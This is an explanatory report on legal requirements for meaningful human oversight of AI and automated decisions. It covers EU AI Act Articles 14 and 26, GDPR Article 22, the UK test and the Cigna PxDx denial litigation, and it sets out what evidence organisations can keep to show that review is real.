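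The people overseeing an AI system must be able to interpret its output correctly. If a sepsis alert shows a probability of 25 percent, staff need to know whether that means sepsis within 12 hours or at any time during the stay.

The people assigned to oversee an AI system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system, "in any particular situation". If an AI model triggers a hard stop, one of them must therefore be able to release the stop.

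Finally, overseers must be able to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state. Stopping an agent immediately may be unsafe if it is halfway through changing a database. A sepsis model should show clearly when it is switched off, or staff will take the absence of alerts to mean that patients are fine.

Article 14 adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so an objection from either reviewer blocks it. EU or national lawmakers can lift the rule for police, migration, border and asylum work where they consider two checks disproportionate, although a false match in these fields can lead to someone being detained.

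### What Article 26 requires of the organisation

The deployer's main duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, Articles 14 and 26 cover three of the four conditions of real oversight (information, competence and authority), but neither mentions the fourth, time. "Support" can reasonably include time, but an organisation that gives a trained reviewer 30 seconds for a case that needs four minutes could try to argue that it doesn't.

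The deployer must also:

- follow the provider's instructions, and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and keep the logs it generates for at least six months
- tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
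- report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first
- inform workers and their representatives before using the system on them at work, and inform anyone about whom an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions.

Because of the duty to suspend, a hospital whose monitoring shows that reviewers miss most of the dangerous errors can't just record the result and keep using the system.

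*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), which was about public services, criticised the draft law for specifying little about what overseers are responsible for. That criticism still has some force in public services, because the final Act describes what reviewers must be able to do but leaves the organisation to decide what they must do with each case.

### When a score counts as the decision

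Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not the software is AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

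In an older page, *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained "solely" as meaning no human involvement in the decision. Read literally, this would let a company avoid the rule by having someone click "approve". European regulators had already rejected this reading in joint guidelines, which require someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

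In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to companies that only supply a score. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how its scoring worked, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the agency, which could, would not owe the person an explanation under these rules. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every consumer loan application from people with low scores.

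A vendor can therefore fall under Article 22 because of how its customers use its score. Loan officers' agreement with the score doesn't prove that they rely on it, since they might have refused the same applicants without it. To test this, a lender could have officers decide 200 applications before seeing the score and again afterwards. Officers who changed 4 decisions would hardly be drawing on the score, but officers who changed 80 would be, even if they signed off each one carefully. The court gave no percentage, so the cases in between remain uncertain.

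### The United Kingdom's test

The UK has kept the concept of a solely automated decision but changed the rules that apply to it. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with more permissive rules on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the statute for law enforcement, now uses the same test.

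The most detailed interpretation is in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

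The reviewer should be meaningfully involved in every decision about a person, and the organisation should record how. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement.

This limits the ways of saving reviewers' time described earlier. If a company reviews 150 of its 500 significant decisions a day, the other 350 are automated, however well it chose the 150. It can openly treat those 350 as automated and provide the safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention on request and a way to contest the result. If the system is accurate, this may protect people better than having reviewers hurriedly sign off all 500. The UK still allows automated decisions using health data and other special categories of data only on narrower grounds, such as explicit consent.

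Some employers may already be making automated decisions without realising it. The ICO published a report on recruitment on the same day as the draft. Chambers' legal commentary, *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, quotes the report's conclusion that employers need more safeguards than they seemed to have, and adds that those without adequate safeguards risk fines.

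The guidance isn't final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and the final version was due that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming in November. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which isn't expected to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account, so it should carry more weight than the guidance.

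### Cigna's bulk denials

Many US states require a company doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, rejected claims without opening the patients' files. Company records showed that they denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

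The 300,000 denials took doctors about 100 hours in total, or about 1.2 seconds each, compared with 20,000 hours at four minutes each. These were different patients' claims, not repeats of a familiar alert, and former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. The figures don't show how many denials were wrong.

The software is called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna pays for the procedure. Cigna says the software is "not powered by AI or an algorithm", in a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025). The claim about AI is plausible, since matching codes against a list needs no machine learning. But a fixed matching procedure is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, and the judge in the case has called PxDx one.

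Cigna also says that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests and treatments, and that other insurers and government health programmes use similar reviews. It adds that nobody is denied care, because the review comes after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test for the patient in the 2023 report, who is a physician.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd removed three plaintiffs because Cigna's evidence showed that PxDx had not processed their insurance claims. He let other legal claims proceed. The plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and he rejected Cigna's view that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling on whether the allegations could go forward, so he did not establish what the doctors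 did.

Two named plaintiffs remain after a third left the case in August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). On 30 October they asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Both sides had proposed a timetable in August under which Cigna would respond by 11 January 2027. Their filing, *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), lists a trial date of 30 November 2027 and mentions a similar class action in Connecticut.

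A system like PxDx might escape some of the European rules. The AI Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The ICO's draft guidance says that a system isn't making a decision when it applies a rule a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An insurer could argue that its list of covered procedures is that kind of rule. The argument looks weak when the question is whether a particular patient needed a test. Even so, organisations shouldn't assume that nominal review will be confined to the most carefully regulated software.

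### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some protect the official's discretion, and some require human input to be meaningful. Green argued that all of them depend on people reliably judging when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence suggests they usually can't do.

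He also argued that such rules can make matters worse. An agency that wants to use a flawed or controversial algorithm can point to the official who reviews its output, and critics may then accept a system they would otherwise have opposed. When something goes wrong, the official is also easier to blame than the agency or the vendor.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all for a given decision before adopting one, and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it. If the agency couldn't show that people would catch the algorithm's errors, it could not cite oversight as a reason to adopt it.

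More recent evidence gives the argument some support. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which systems that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time. When those systems later gave wrong guidance, people were worse at noticing even obvious errors. An agency that tests its reviewers only in the first week could therefore overestimate how well they will catch errors later.

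One reply is that human review has purposes besides catching errors. A benefits claimant may want to explain something that isn't in the data, and to have a person answer for the decision. These purposes don't depend on how many errors reviewers catch. But a reviewer who signs without reading doesn't listen to the claimant either, so this is a better argument for giving claimants a proper hearing than for requiring a signature.

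People's ability to oversee a system also depends on how the work is designed. Reviewers did far better in one of the earlier experiments with AI agents than in the other, and people who were more accurate than an AI tended to improve on its results. These findings are a good answer to the view that oversight never works, which the forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* comes close to taking. They are a weaker answer to Green, who asks agencies to show that their own arrangement works.

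In 2023 the legal scholar Johann Laux proposed institutions that assume from the start that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and that check the overseers themselves. A programme of seeded errors does something similar inside one organisation.

The most practical objection to Green's proposal is that a strict test for new systems could preserve a worse process for years, since agencies rarely have to prove that their existing human decisions are any good. Some evidence can also come only from live use, because catch rates change as errors become rarer and reviewers get used to the system. A reasonable compromise would be to require a silent trial and a small supervised group before wide use, with stricter proof where a wrong decision could take away someone's income or liberty. This keeps most of the proposal but lets agencies gather the proof in stages.

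### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her 2019 article, Elish describes how the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it from criticism.

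One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts nevertheless emphasised the operators' mistakes.

A later case shows why blame is hard to divide. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but Uber had given her alone the dull task of watching a car that rarely needed her to intervene. Federal investigators also criticised the company for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, but prosecutors did not charge it.

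The AI Act places the duties in Articles 14 and 26 on the provider and the deployer, not on the individual reviewer. An organisation can follow the same principle when it investigates a missed error. Before disciplining anyone, it should plant the same error in other reviewers' work and check whether they catch it. If most of them miss it too, it should change the task.

### Evidence that the review is real

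Deployers need to be able to show how they use, monitor and log each system and how they escalate problems, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The tests and records that an organisation needs anyway to run the system well are better evidence than a policy document, which only describes what should happen.

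| Duty | Evidence to keep | What is too weak alone |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits (Article 14) | Results on local cases, a list of known failures, and scores on practice cases that include them | A record of who attended training |
| Stay aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Catch rates for seeded errors, by type of error and over time | A warning on the screen |
| Interpret the output (Article 14) | A calibration table, and a short test of what reviewers think each output means | The vendor's manual |
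| Disregard or reverse the output (Article 14) | Audited overrides, and a written rule that nobody is penalised for a reasonable one | An override button |
| Stop the system (Article 14) | Dates and results of drills, including what state the system was left in | A diagram showing the stop button |
| Confirm an identification twice (Article 14) | Two timed entries, with proof that the second person couldn't see the first answer | Two signatures on one form |
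| Assign suitable people (Article 26) | Qualifications, cases per shift, minutes per case and authority to change the outcome | A job title |
| Monitor, report and suspend (Article 26) | Monthly results, incident reports, and decisions to continue or stop | An annual statement that all is well |
| Inform people (Article 26) | Dated copies of the notices and who received them | A general privacy policy |
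| Avoid a solely automated decision (GDPR Article 22) | A comparison of decisions made before and after reviewers saw the score | The approval rate |
| Meaningful involvement (UK) | For each decision, who reviewed it, what they saw, when they decided and what they could change | Spot checks |

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed its outputs. High agreement with a good system is harmless if the organisation also has a recent catch rate, but without one it has little evidence to show a regulator.

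Software should collect most of the record for each decision, since reviewers who must justify every approval will soon paste in the same sentence each time. A short written reason is more useful for reversals, difficult cases and a random sample of approvals.

The legal minimum for keeping the system's logs is six months, but disputes can last much longer. The Cigna denials in the 2023 report date from 2022, and the trial is due in late 2027. An organisation should keep the evidence of review for as long as someone can challenge the decision, within the limits data protection law sets on storing personal data. That evidence includes the version of the model and the screen the reviewer saw, since both may have changed by the time of a dispute.

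The file will sometimes contain bad results. If reviewers catch 30 percent of seeded errors and the organisation changes nothing, it has documented that its oversight is nominal. The file should also record what the organisation did in response, such as cutting the caseload, and the catch rate when it tested again.
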